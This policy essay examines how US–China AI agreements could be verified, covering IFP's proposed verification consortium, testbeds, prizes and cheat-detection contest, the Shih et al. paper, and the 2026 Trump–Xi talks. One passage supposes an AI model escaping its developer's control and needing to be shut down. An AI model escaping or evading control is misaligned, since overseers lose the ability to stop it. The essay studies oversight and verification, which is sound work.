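IFP's August 2026 plan turns the general request into specific projects. Its main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, which would bring together companies, philanthropists and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. IFP argues that no organisation is now responsible for having verification tools ready if governments suddenly need them. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, pay research teams and advise American diplomats.

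| Project | Purpose | Cost or funding that IFP mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Set goals and deadlines, and give grants | No total |
| Hardware testbeds | Let teams build, tamper with and break prototypes | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
| Small prizes | Solve well-defined problems, such as faster cryptographic proofs | No total |
| Contest with mock agreements | Test whole systems against people trying to cheat | No total |
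| Verifiable data centre | Show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost | No total |
| DARPA programme | Build complete prototypes | No total |
| National Science Foundation programme | Fund the underlying science | Could use part of $1.5 billion already set aside for new research organisations |

DARPA is the US military's agency for advanced research. IFP cites DARPA's Project Vela as the precedent, although Vela began only after the nuclear test ban talks had opened.

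The plan is hard to price without the missing totals. IFP quotes RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a large version. As a rough guess, three testbeds at $30 million each and one pilot data centre at $50 million would cost $140 million, before salaries. That is about a fifth of Vela's annual spending by the early 1960s, in today's money.

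IFP wants the secure data centre and the verifiable one to be separate facilities, because monitoring equipment can give spies and attackers new ways in. The same risk is a problem for the mutually trusted data centre, which would have to be both secure and verifiable. This conflict between security and verification would exist under almost any treaty that used such a facility, so researchers can study it before anyone chooses a rule.

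Small prizes have sped up zero-knowledge cryptography, a neighbouring field. ZPrize, a series of industry-funded competitions, paid out more than $4 million. Average improvements ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold by category, with a gain of up to 150-fold in one. Proofs of training are still at least 1,000 times slower than ordinary training, so several such rounds might be necessary, but the prizes were cheap.

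The contest is more ambitious. IFP describes it roughly like this:

1. AI companies and governments describe agreements they might want one day.
2. Teams from companies or national AI institutes propose verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and pick the best proposals.
3. Each successful team gets a cluster of less than 1 megawatt, on which it runs real AI work.
4. The teams make mock agreements with each other, for example to run finished models but not to train new ones.
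5. A team can win a prize by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team has broken one.

Scher and Thiergart's figures for power use imply that a cluster of that size could run about 800 H100s. That is enough to test seals, taps and recomputation under realistic conditions. But the violations that Baker and colleagues worry about involve thousands of chips, so the contest would not show how well the methods work at that scale. IFP also warns that no contest will produce attacks as strong as a state's. The judges' review on paper partly makes up for this, because judges can consider what would happen if a government blackmailed an employee or planted a backdoor in a chip factory, which contestants are unlikely to do.

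IFP also argues for preparing now because, if automated research causes serious harm and governments have no precise tools, public pressure may push them into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Verification research would help avoid this even if no treaty followed, although a purely domestic rule would need less of that research. IFP thinks the US government could probably enforce limits at home today through the threat of legal action.

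### A small field and some nearby money

IFP optimistically counts about 50 people in the field, roughly as many as worked full-time at the seismologists' data centre in Arlington. A few large grants could quickly change a field this small, though new teams would need time to learn it.

Some of the funding offered in 2026 could help treaty verification indirectly. fundsforNGOs' *CFPs* (2026) lists an American programme, the Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project, that offered between $1 million and $50 million for a system to verify the origin and authenticity of chips and other AI equipment. The system is meant to secure the supply chain rather than to verify a treaty, but it would also be useful for a chip register.

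In Britain, Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in general, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Researchers will get capacity from British cloud companies rather than cash. That could help with work on recomputation software or zero-knowledge proofs. It would probably help less with work on taps and enclosures, because researchers need to open machines and attach equipment to them, which cloud companies do not normally allow.

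### Researchers from both sides

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published the paper by Shih and colleagues. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They explain how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure.

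The paper says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. It presents the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious measures, and doesn't propose a treaty.

Its main value may be that Chinese researchers helped to write it. IFP, by contrast, thinks a quick start is probably more important than international support. It admits that foreign governments might trust the technology less if the US government helped to develop it, and that ideally several governments would take part or at least be able to observe.

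In the invented timetable from the opening section, joint testing took seven months off the time needed to win the other side's trust. On those numbers, IFP's choice saves time only if arranging joint work would delay the start by more than seven months. Such a delay is quite possible, given how slowly the two governments have moved. A reasonable compromise would be for American teams to start alone and publish their designs in full, except for anything that export controls cover. Chinese teams would then attack those designs or build their own versions as soon as they could.

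### What the two governments are discussing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Is there a rule that data-centre monitoring could check? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Official discussion of AI safety | No |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about serious incidents | No |
| Shenzhen, November | People to take part in major military decisions; unspecified "joint guardrails" | Not for military decisions; unclear for the guardrails |
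| Miami, December (planned) | – | – |

Expectations for the September summit in Washington were low. On the first day, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it did produce what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

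US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. They had also agreed to warn each other directly about serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

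The presidents came closer to a rule in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The technologies in the earlier sections would do little to verify this. An inspector would need to see inside military command systems, and even then could not easily tell whether an officer had considered a decision or just approved the machine's recommendation.

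The plan to exchange testing practices is more helpful to verification researchers. If the two governments ever wanted to rely on each other's safety tests, they would need secure evaluation, and attestation to show that the model in use is the one that passed. The warning channel could create a similar need, because a government that hears a rival's model has escaped will want evidence that the rival has shut it down.

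This puts the present near the early end of the middle starting point, the period between a request for research and the start of talks on a limit. Governments gave the Berkner panel and the Group of Scientific Experts much clearer instructions than AI researchers have now. AI researchers have only an open letter, a think tank's plan and a dialogue about other matters.

### Whether political will is the real bottleneck

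Many people doubt that better verification tools would make much difference, because neither government seems to want a limit. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls, which he considers the only way to change China's calculation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes a more modest proposal, "AI safety in parallel". If each country mainly improves safety at home, neither has made the other a promise that needs verifying.

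Chinese leaders have expressed more concern about AI than Trump has, but this doesn't mean they want to limit it. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Days earlier, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

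By contrast, IFP argues that better verification would widen the range of possible agreements. If governments could check compliance with a narrow limit without intrusive inspections or shutdowns, each would have to give up less, and some that would otherwise refuse an agreement might accept one. Shih and colleagues also think verification could expand the scope for cooperation. Neither argument depends on the research changing what governments ultimately want.

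Verification could reduce one kind of reluctance that Trump has expressed about limiting AI. In an interview in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that left the United States well behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). A limit that could be shown to apply to both countries would answer that objection. But in September he said that whoever wins AI wins. If he sees AI as a race with a prize for the winner, proof that China is obeying a limit is no reason for the United States to accept one too.

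IFP's plan could make an agreement both easier and harder to reach. Besides verification research, IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which it thinks could increase America's advantage in computing power from about 10-fold to more than 100-fold. With other measures, the American lead in AI might grow from 8 months to over two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would let the United States take more care and strengthen its position in negotiations. But China might then see a limit as a way to keep it two years behind, and an American president with a two-year lead might see less need for a deal. Whether pressure helps depends on whether Chinese leaders fear unsafe AI more than permanent inferiority, and outsiders have little evidence of which they fear more.

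The historical evidence favours the sceptics on whether verification tools can persuade governments to negotiate, since neither AVNG nor the seismologists' first network design did so. There is better evidence that tools can help governments that are already interested. Better seismology probably helped lower the American demand for inspections before 1963, though not by enough for a full test ban.

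Political will can also change faster than anyone can build hardware. In late September Trump wanted to leave AI where it was. On 19 November he told the other leaders in Shenzhen "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he conceded that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The next day, jacquesthibs reports, he said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's official record of the meeting adds little detail, and these statements may not lead to anything. But a government that can move this far in eight weeks could want an agreement before a two-year research programme is half finished, or stop wanting one just as quickly.

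Political will may well be the tighter constraint, but that is not a reason to wait. The research costs little and requires no agreement between the two governments. Most of the people who would do it are engineers and cryptographers, who could do little to persuade Trump or Xi instead. One danger is that an administration that dislikes limits on AI could satisfy the July letter by funding research and then declare the study complete, as happened with the Trilateral Initiative.

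### Setting priorities without negotiators

Mock agreements could give researchers specific rules to work on before governments choose one. IFP's examples include bans on training new models, using AI for certain dangerous virology and running a particular set of weights. Each is specific enough for a team to build a verification system, try to cheat it and count how often the cheating succeeds. A much harder example is a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer, which IFP thinks may be impossible to verify even in principle. It would be useful to find out whether that is true before a negotiator proposes such a rule.

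A contest that used only one mock agreement would repeat the mistake of betting on a single rule. Using several that are as different as possible would be better, such as a compute cap, a limit on perplexity like OpenAI's, safety tests before release, and a delay before a company uses its newest model for research. Funders could then prioritize tools that work under most of them.

There are questions that a contest can't settle:

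- A contest can measure what it costs to catch 95 per cent of violations, but governments have to decide whether 95 per cent is enough.
- Contestants have no state secrets at stake, so their willingness to admit inspectors says little about how much access a real government would allow.
- Judges can disqualify a team that fails a check, while governments would have to agree on whether a failed check was cheating or a fault, and what to do about it.

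The UK–Norway exercises had the same limitation. A contest between American companies and the British AI institute would also reveal nothing about what China would accept.

Joint research is better at that. If Chinese engineers refuse to work with a particular device, or ask for a different one, the Americans learn something they could not learn from any contest at home. Unofficial experts can still misjudge their own governments, which is presumably why Shih and colleagues want to involve public authorities.

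The easiest improvement would be for the governments to give researchers direction. IFP recommends using the new dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each country would use, and whether the two would check each other or rely on a third party. They could do this without agreeing to any limit. Even a short list of claims that both would like to be able to check, perhaps starting with the pre-release tests already on the agenda, would help engineers more than additional signatures would.
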